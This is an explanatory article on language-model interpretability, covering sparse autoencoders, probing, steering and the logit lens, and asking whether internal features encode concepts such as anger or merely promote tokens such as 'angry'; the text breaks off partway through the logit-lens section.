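# What Internal Features of Language Models Encode: Concepts or the Tokens They Promote

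## What a feature is and what it might encode

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It does this through billions of arithmetic operations, whose intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how these networks arrive at their output, split the activations into components, called features, that they can single out and measure. They give many features names, such as "anger", "Paris" or "the assistant". The name "anger" suggests that the model has some internal representation of anger, but the feature might mainly make the model more likely to write the word "angry". Researchers cannot tell from the name alone which is true, and much of what they conclude from features depends on the answer.

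### From a sentence to its next word

A language model given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "The" is usually one token, while "Eiffel" may take two or three. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. In models of the size researchers usually study, each vector is a list of several thousand numbers.

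These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, which is how anything about the tower can reach the position of the final word, "in". The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it finds: each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. There is one such vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

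stream after layer ℓ = stream before layer ℓ + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token, called a logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so a token whose logit is 2 points above another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Here "Paris" should be among the most probable tokens. The model outputs a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process to produce the next one.

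Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to calculate how much each component contributes directly to a given token's logit. A vector that a layer adds to the stream directly raises the logits of tokens whose unembedding columns point in a similar direction. It can also affect the next word indirectly, when later layers use it to compute something else.

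Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case of a model with no layers, which has only the direct route. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Its vector for "Barack" both encodes that word and promotes "Obama". Real models have many layers that could do further computation, but they still have the direct route.

### Two sides of a feature

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers typically mean a property of the input that humans can interpret, which they also call a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the two, which is more useful for the question here. They use "feature" to mean a number that the network computes and "concept" to mean a characteristic that an input has or lacks. They call a feature interpretable if its values follow the presence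 or absence of a single concept.

Geometrically, a feature (also called a latent) is a direction in a model's activations, with a strength that varies from input to input. Ferrando and colleagues trace the idea that directions carry meaning to word vectors from 2013, where subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the result to "France" gives a vector close to "Paris". A concept, in the strict sense needed here, is content that stays the same when the wording, the language and the next word change. For example, if a woman in a scene slams a door and refuses to speak, her anger is still there when the scene is paraphrased or translated into Polish, and whether the next word is "furious" or "then".

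A feature does two jobs, and it helps to write them down separately:

strength = how far the residual stream points along the feature's reading direction

contribution = strength × the feature's writing direction

A feature's reading direction determines when it fires, and its writing direction determines what it changes. Researchers sometimes use a single vector for both, but sparse autoencoders, the small networks that produce most of the features in current research, learn two. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes their encoder as the detecting part and their decoder as the generating part. The two directions don't necessarily match, so a feature could fire on one thing and promote something quite different, as the vector for "Barack" does.

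The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) draws a parallel distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where he says that most theories of mental content rest on information, on use, or on both. A state represents cats under an information principle if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, and under a use principle if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Chalmers notes that information seems to work well for perception and less well for abstract contents such as addition or democracy, while use often leaves the content indeterminate. Researchers who name a feature after the texts that activate it rely on information, and those who name it after what it makes the model write rely on use. Two people could therefore give the same feature different names without either being wrong.

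### Three readings of an "anger" feature

Suppose a feature fires on "I am absolutely furious about this" but not on a neutral sentence, and someone labels it "anger". Keeman (2026) uses the first sentence in *AIPsy-Affect*, a single-author preprint, to show that this evidence doesn't establish whether the model detected anger or the word "furious".

If the feature encodes whether the input contains anger words, it should also fire on "The word 'angry' has five letters" and "Nobody was angry". It should not fire on an angry scene that never names the emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares such a detector to a screening test for depression that detects only patients who say they are depressed.

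To find out whether the feature encodes anger itself, researchers need texts that convey anger without using words for it. Keeman provides a set of these. In one scene, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty, with his brother's signature on six withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. A matched version has the same man, brother, papers and phone, but the fund has grown by four percent and the six entries are automatic deposits. A feature that fires on the first text but not the second cannot be responding to emotion words.

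A feature that fires on a story about rage at a financial betrayal could be responding to the theft, or to words like "withdrawal" that are common in such stories. Keeman separates these possibilities by crossing eight emotions with six kinds of situation, so that rage also appears in medical failures and inheritance disputes, and financial betrayal also appears with grief or terror. If the feature fired on rage in all six situations, and much less on grief in the same situations, that would be good evidence that it encodes the concept of rage. Firing on the same scenes in other languages would strengthen that evidence.

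The remaining possibility is that the feature makes the model more likely to write "angry" and "wrath". Testing this requires changing the feature and looking at the output, because reading more texts won't show it directly. If turning the feature up on a bland prompt raises the probability of those words, and turning it down in an angry passage lowers it, the feature promotes them. If little else changes, such as how the model answers questions about the scene, promoting those words may be the feature's main function.

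The tokens that activate a feature can be very different from the tokens it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested two features from Google's Gemma 2 models by increasing each one while the model continued a sentence beginning "She saw". The first feature activates on the word "primary". A moderate increase had no visible effect, and a large one made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The second feature promotes "hair", although "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it most. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, and at a higher strength it only repeated "hair". Arad and colleagues call the first kind an input feature and the second an output feature.

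One feature may fit several of the three readings at once. This would be unsurprising in a network that predicts text, since angry words are likely to come next in angry scenes. Arad and colleagues report that features rarely score high as both input and output features, but this doesn't rule out such mixtures. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear among the tokens it promotes, as read off with a method called the logit lens. A feature that fires on "phone" and "again" in the college-fund scene and promotes "furious" would have an input score close to zero, even if it tracked anger perfectly. The finding distinguishes features by their input and output tokens, and a concept detector could fall into either group.

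### Four ways to examine a feature

In probing, researchers collect activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If a linear classifier succeeds on new texts, its weights define a direction that carries information about the property.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. If the text changes as expected, the direction can influence the output, at least at that strength.

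Ablation means removing a feature from the activations, for instance by setting its strength to zero, and measuring what changes. A large change suggests that the model used the feature for that input, though removing it can also push the activations into states that never occur in normal use.

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what information those activations carry. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations at one place after another and found that some in a middle layer were especially important for bringing "Paris" back.

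Probing tests only what information can be read from a model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues point out that even a very accurate probe shows a correlation, and the model may not use the information. The other three methods test for effects, but a feature that affects the next word could encode a concept or merely promote that word.

The case is stronger when the two kinds of evidence agree. Chalmers cites a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read from the network's activations whether a black tile was on square e4. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white tile there, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

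### A monitor and a steering tool

Which reading is right matters most when someone wants to use a feature. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a conversation turns angry needs a feature that fires whenever anger is present, regardless of what the feature does to the output. It should fire even when a customer writes three cold sentences and never names the emotion. A feature that detects only words for anger would miss that customer and raise a false alarm on a dictionary entry for "anger". A feature that fires only when the model is about to write "wrath" would miss every angry message that the model answers calmly.

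By contrast, someone who wants to steer a model into writing a convincingly angry character needs a direction that changes the output, even if it is bad at detecting anger in other people's text. The "primary" feature would detect its word well but is useless for steering. A feature that only promotes vocabulary may fill the page with the word "angry" without making the character sound angry.

The best detector and the best steering direction can also differ for a statistical reason. Suppose that one coordinate of the residual stream rises with both anger and exclamation marks, and another rises with exclamation marks alone. The best detector of anger subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the punctuation and leaves the anger. Steering with the same combination raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so part of the push goes into an unintended change in punctuation.

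Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured the size of this problem in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their starting point was the mean difference Δμ, the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. They then built a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

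where Σ describes how activations vary within each group and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ the direction corrects heavily for that variation, as the detector in the punctuation example does. With a very large λ it becomes the plain mean difference. To keep the comparison fair, they set the strength of each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

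In all three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that steered best. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better, and this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The result covers two concepts and directions computed by formula, so it may not apply exactly to probes trained in other ways. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 when used for steering, while an average of several probes scored 0.530.

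Researchers can sometimes narrow the gap between detection and steering with little loss of detection accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to activation directions with large effects on later computation. Median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. A single direction can then serve tolerably for both monitoring and steering, but finding one requires measuring its effects as well as its accuracy.

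## How activations are decomposed into features

A language model's neurons, the individual numbers that each feed-forward block computes, are hard to use as units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. It holds that a model represents far more properties of text than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference because only a few properties matter at any one token, and properties that rarely occur together rarely interfere. If this is right, a neuron is one coordinate in the space that contains these directions, and it responds to every property whose direction has a component along it.

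A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. From an activation x, the encoder computes a list z of feature strengths, usually much longer than x itself. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

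The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and the b terms are learned constants. W_enc holds the features' reading directions and W_dec their writing directions. To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, collect the activations at one place in the model, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) grows with the number or size of the non-zero strengths, and λ sets its weight.

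### An example with two numbers and three features

Suppose that x = (3, 4) and that three features write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Borrowing an illustration from Leask and colleagues, the first could stand for "blue", the second for "square" and the third for "blue square". There are two simple ways to rebuild x exactly:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

The reconstruction error is zero for both solutions. If S is the sum of the strengths and λ is 1, the loss is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours the single "blue square" feature.

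The encoder now has to produce the strengths 0, 0 and 5. If each feature read along the same direction that it writes, the results would be 3, 4 and 5. All three features would fire, and the decoder would return (6, 8), which is twice too large. The encoder can avoid this if "blue" reads along (1, −1) and "square" along (−1.5, 1). Their results are then −1 and −0.5, which σ turns into zeros, and only "blue square" fires, at 5. The "blue" feature still writes along (1, 0), but it now detects blue only when square is weaker. A feature's two directions can therefore differ even when training works perfectly, because the encoder has to tell overlapping features apart and the decoder only has to add them up.

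*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) tested the encoder and the writing directions separately by counting the features whose estimated causal effect exceeded a fixed threshold. The trained SAE had 328. Randomizing the writing directions reduced the count to 225, and shuffling the trained directions among the features reduced it to 170. Using a random encoder raised it to 3,040 because nearly all of the roughly 16,000 features then fired, which suggests that much of what an encoder learns is when to keep features off.

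### What the variants change

The original ReLU design sets negative strengths to zero and penalises the sum of the rest. The penalty also shrinks strengths that should be large. In the example, the loss is lowest when "blue square" has strength 4.5, although only a strength of 5 reconstructs x exactly.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. With k = 1, the results 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0 and 5 without any change to the reading directions. But every token gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated its context. During training, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead, so some tokens can use more features than others.

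In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has a learned threshold. Values below it become zero, and values above it stay unchanged. The "blue square" feature needs such a threshold because its value on a plain square, x = (0, 4), is 3.2, so it would otherwise activate by mistake. A threshold of 4 prevents this and keeps the full strength of 5 for a blue square. Training penalizes the number of active features, so large strengths are penalized no more than small ones.

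Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term instead. The features come in a fixed order, and training requires the first group to reconstruct the activation on its own, the first two groups to reconstruct it together, and so on. The earliest features therefore have to be useful across many texts, which makes the SAE more likely to keep "blue" and "square" than to replace them with a feature for each combination.

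None of these losses refers to concepts or to the next token, and the SAE receives only x. A feature along a component that many activations share lowers the loss, whether they share it because the texts are about anger or because the model is about to write "the". People who inspect the features afterwards give them names such as "anger".

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found features with quite different roles in the same sparse autoencoders. They studied three variants with about 65,000 features each, trained on the activations after layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Some features carried stored facts, such as which country a city is in. Others supported operations on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and copying the word that followed it. In the TopK variant, they selected 2,828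 features for the city task and 5 for copying, with no overlap. They used different selection methods for the two tasks, so these counts don't show which kind of feature is more common.

Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Few features had the same effect every time. For features that represent operations such as copying, the effects mostly varied widely, as one would expect if the word to be copied changes with each prompt. A copying feature like this has no fixed subject or fixed list of promoted tokens, so neither a concept name like "anger" nor a token name like "angry" would suit it.

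### Transcoders and supervised directions

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It takes the vector that enters a feed-forward block and predicts the vector that the block adds to the residual stream:

loss = ‖FF(x) − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

where FF(x) is the block's output. Its features therefore describe what the block computes, whereas an SAE's features describe what the stream contains. One feature could read "Eiffel Tower" from the input and write something about Paris to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. Researchers use these to build attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another on a particular prompt. Peng and colleagues put all these methods under the SAE heading, which is convenient but hides the change of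 target.

Supervised methods start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. The simplest direction is the difference of means, the Δμ that Sadeghi and Becker started from. A linear probe learns a direction w and a constant b so that 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. Neither method involves a dictionary size or a sparsity setting, but both depend on the texts, because any other difference between the two groups can enter the direction. If all the angry texts contain "furious" and none of the calm ones do, the "anger" direction will include the word. An SAE can be trained without contrasting groups of texts, though someone still has to choose texts to interpret its features.

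Training SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use public collections of trained SAEs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models and includes transcoders, and Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs recover the units that a model uses, a larger SAE should contain all the features of a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one lacked the capacity to represent. Leask and colleagues tested this with two Gemma Scope SAEs and eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The eight GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

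Their first method, stitching, was to move features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and check whether reconstruction improved. Beforehand, they sorted the features by the cosine similarity between writing directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Features from the 1,536-feature dictionary tended to improve reconstruction if their closest match in the 768-feature one had a similarity below 0.7. There were 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure", whose closest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information altogether. Features above 0.7 tended to make reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same content.

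Some of the larger dictionary's features resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features, like "blue square" in the example. To decompose such features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the writing directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The features it found in one for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with "R".

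A feature that anyone would name after Einstein thus seems to contain a component for the spelling of his name, so a single direction can mix concept and token. That component could come from the model having read the token or from its preparing to write it, and the decomposition doesn't distinguish the two.

As a check, Leask and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the parts and asked it to choose the matching original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it is itself an SAE whose sparsity limit and size someone had to choose. Its parts show that the original features can be divided further, but they are no more likely to be final units, and Leask and colleagues don't claim they are. They advise trying several SAE sizes and using whichever suits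 the task.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights set by a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in this seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

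Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Features without a match were harder to describe on average, but some had clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.1.

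The result depends on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement between smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that it had initialised every Gemma Scope SAE with the same seed, so agreement between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers may come partly from the shared seed.

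Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features reappeared across training runs more often than Paulo and Belrose reported, though with a smaller dictionary and a different model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

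Unstable features, those that failed to reappear, also contributed less to next-token prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and passed the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features made prediction only slightly worse, even when they removed four times as many to allow for these features firing less often. Removing stable features hurt prediction much more. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. But many stable features respond to a single word or a few synonyms, so stability isn't a test of whether a feature encodes a concept.

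As a group, the unstable features occupy roughly the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space in each run, but the SAE seems to divide that region differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered features outside the plane almost every time, but those inside it reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. An unstable feature may therefore reflect something real in the model, even though its exact direction is arbitrary. Sharing a plane was enough to make features unstable in the artificial data, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

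### Dictionaries with random parts

A more basic worry is that SAEs would produce interpretable-looking features from almost anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports this result for many settings across a wide range of Pythia model sizes.

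In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known features of which about 20 were active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations (an explained variance of about 0.67) but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. On the same activations, TopK found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

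On real activations there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three handicapped versions. One had random writing directions that never changed. A "soft-frozen" version could move its writing directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. The last had random, fixed reading directions. They scored each version on probing, where the best single feature has to separate texts with a concept from texts without it, and on editing. In an editing test, they copied feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still reporting that people there speak French. These are the averages over three seeds for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

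| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen writing directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen writing directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen reading directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the trained version scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

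The handicapped versions are only partly random, because training can still shape the other half of each one. Probing uses only feature strengths, which come from the encoder, so an SAE with frozen writing directions can still learn to detect concepts. Under the soft limit, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a component of 0.6 along something new. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which cuts that component to about 0.31. Probing scores then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and editing scores from 0.728 to 0.681, so this freedom to change explains little of the result. When the reading directions are random, some of the 73,728 features will line up with a given concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best one.

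Trained SAEs still did significantly better than the handicapped versions in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, across two designs and three places in two models. The editing scores from the other two places are hard to use, because trained and handicapped versions all scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since the score averages success at changing the country with success at leaving everything else alone.

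Noise in the tests may also hide real differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests and the source of Korznikov and colleagues' probing and editing measures. Two of its other measures were unfit for use. The rest varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed, and were worse than assumed at separating good SAEs from bad ones. Reproducibility across seeds may be a better check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features reappeared from run to run, although the features' descriptions could still score highly.

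### Finding concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds. They accept that simpler methods often do better when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer. In one evaluation they discuss, Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform those trained directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations. *Steering LLMs?* reports that SAEs steer models nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method when researchers use labelled data to choose the features, though prompting still works better.

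Peng and colleagues think SAEs are strongest at finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates, and the researcher can test each one against data. Differences between seeds do less harm here, because a missing feature means a missed candidate rather than a false conclusion. Someone building an anger monitor already has the concept, so on this view a probe is the better starting point. An SAE would be more useful for finding what else the model represents when a customer is angry.

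## Describing a feature by what activates it and by what it promotes

A trained SAE gives each feature a reading direction, a writing direction and an index number, but no name. Naming 65,000 features by hand would take too long, so researchers have language models write short descriptions, called labels. A label can be based on the passages that activate the feature or on the tokens the feature promotes, and these two kinds of label can describe the same feature quite differently.

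### Labels from activating passages

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual procedure for describing a feature to 2023, when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token. They then give a handful of passages, mostly those where it fires most strongly, to a second language model, the explainer, which describes what the passages have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, offers such labels for many SAEs.

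The explainer may pick out the wrong pattern, so researchers also score the labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses simulation scoring, in which another model takes the label and a passage and estimates how strongly the feature should fire on each token. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the true strengths. In generation scoring, a model writes new sentences to fit the label, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them.

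*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a label that fails the second kind of test. Neuronpedia's label for one feature of Gemma-2-9B was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons, written to fit that label, did not activate the feature. A sentence about the core library of Dart, a programming language, activated it at a strength of 136, above the recorded maximum of 81. The label wasn't exactly wrong, since it covers text about Dart, but it was far too broad to predict when the feature would activate.

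Some of these failures come from the model that writes the labels. On one layer of the same model, Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini writes, scored 21% on He and colleagues' generation test, while labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%. Other failures come from writing the label in a single pass. *SAGE* (2025) points out that nobody tests such labels before using them, and that they do badly on features that respond to several distinct patterns. *SAGE* and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) therefore have a language model propose several hypotheses, test them on the feature and revise them. Comparing the labels of related features takes less work. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) caught some wrong GPT-3.5 labels because closely related features in GPT-2 had inconsistent labels.

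The label a feature gets also depends on which texts the researchers search. A label written from English passages may not hold in another language, such as Serbian. If none of the texts activate a feature, it looks "dead" and gets no label.

Testing and revising would fix many of these problems, but it wouldn't show whether a feature encodes anger or words for anger. A model asked to write sentences about anger will probably use "furious" or "angry" in some of them. A feature that detects only those words would fire on those sentences, and the label "anger" would pass the test. To catch the error, the test would need texts like Keeman's college-fund scene, which clearly conveys anger without using words for it. Ordinary generation scoring doesn't require such texts.

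These scores also don't measure how the feature affects the output, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite two studies that illustrate the problem. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that neurons labelled by Bills and colleagues' method lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that several scores based on activating texts were negatively correlated with a score based on intervening in the model.

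### Reading a direction as a list of tokens

The other standard description starts from the feature's writing direction, d. Since the unembedding turns a vector in the residual stream into logits, researchers can apply it to d directly:

score of token t = (unembedding column of t) · d

This is the logit lens applied to a feature. According to the lens, the feature promotes the highest-scoring tokens most and suppresses the lowest-scoring ones.

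Take a model whose residual stream has only two numbers and whose vocabulary has four tokens, and suppose that a feature writes along d = (2, 1):

| Token | Unembedding column | Score | Score with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| furious | (2, 1) | 5 | 2.53 |
| angry | (2, 0) | 4 | 1.26 |
| the | (0, 3) | 3 | 3.79 |
| calm | (−2, 0) | −4 | −1.26 |

The score for "furious" is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Going by the third column, most people would call this an anger feature.

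The last column adds the normalization that real models apply just before the unembedding. They rescale the residual stream to a standard size and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The root mean square of d is √2.5, or about 1.58, so the rescaled vector is (1.26, 0.63). With learned weights of 0.5 and 2, it becomes (0.63, 1.26), and "the" moves from third place to first. Only the learned weights can change the order of the tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include the normalization, while others multiply the direction by the unembedding without it.

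In a real model, normalization divides by the size of the whole residual stream, which includes everything else the model has computed, so the lens scores rank tokens but don't give the actual changes in their logits. They also don't show how the effect varies with the feature's strength. Without normalization, the toy feature at strength 0.5 raises the logit of "furious" by 4.5 relative to "calm", which multiplies the odds of "furious" over "calm" by about 90. At strength 1, it multiplies them by about 8,100. A feature may therefore have hardly any direct effect on the next token when it is weakly active, even if it dominates the prediction at full strength.

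The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and applied it to the whole residual stream after each layer of GPT-2, to see how the model's next-token prediction developed. Geva and colleagues extended the idea to feed-forward blocks. Each neuron in a block adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so the lens can turn every neuron into a list of tokens it promotes. Many of these lists had a recognizable theme, and in 2022 Geva and colleagues described the blocks as promoting concepts in vocabulary space. A "concept" here is a theme that the promoted tokens share, so a neuron that promotes "angry" and "furious" would count as promoting a concept even if it never activated on text describing an angry scene.

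### What the token lists look like

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) took SAE features from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and looked at each feature's scores for the whole vocabulary instead of just the top few tokens. For most features, the scores roughly formed a bell curve with some outliers, and the outliers at the top were often related words. For example, one feature's top tokens were related to statistics. The most suppressed tokens usually made no sense as a group.

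The scores of other features had quite different distributions, which Bloom and Lin classified by spread, asymmetry and the weight of the tails. Some "prediction features" promote a whole grammatical or typographical class, such as digits or verbs ending in "-ing". "Local context features" promote very few tokens, and the most extreme ones promote tokens that close a bracket or a quotation. "Partition features" promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the other half, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. "Suppression features" are similar but lopsided, and Bloom and Lin weren't sure that they form a separate group.

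A feature that raises the score of every token without a leading space helps determine whether the model continues the current word. The tokens it promotes share no topic, so someone reading only the top ten might well miss the pattern. Bloom and Lin therefore borrowed a test from genetics, where researchers check whether a known set of genes is unusually active in some tissue. They rank all tokens by how much the feature raises their scores, then go down the list, adding to a running total when a token belongs to a chosen set, such as words in capitals, and subtracting when it doesn't. If the total rises steeply near the top of the list, the feature promotes the set.

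One feature's top tokens suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters after a space, but testing the full distribution showed that it promoted tokens in capitals generally. For another feature, the test gave a misleading result, indicating that the feature promoted boys' names. Those names did score higher than girls' names, but the feature also promoted titles such as "Mr", its most suppressed tokens were largely female, and it often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". It looks like a feature about gender, so "boys' names" would have been a poor label. The test could only confirm or reject the sets of tokens that Bloom and Lin had thought to include.

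The analysis mostly covers a single layer of a small model and doesn't include a count of how common each kind of feature is. Still, many of these features would be hard to describe as representing a subject matter.

### Where the lens goes wrong

The lens treats a direction as if it went straight to the unembedding. In practice, a feature from layer 8 of a 32-layer model passes 24 more layers that can respond to it. Suppose that a later block in the toy model reacts to the anger feature by adding (−3, 0). The combined effect of the feature is then (2, 1) + (−3, 0) = (−1, 1), and without normalization the four scores become:

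furious −1, angry −2, the 3, calm 2

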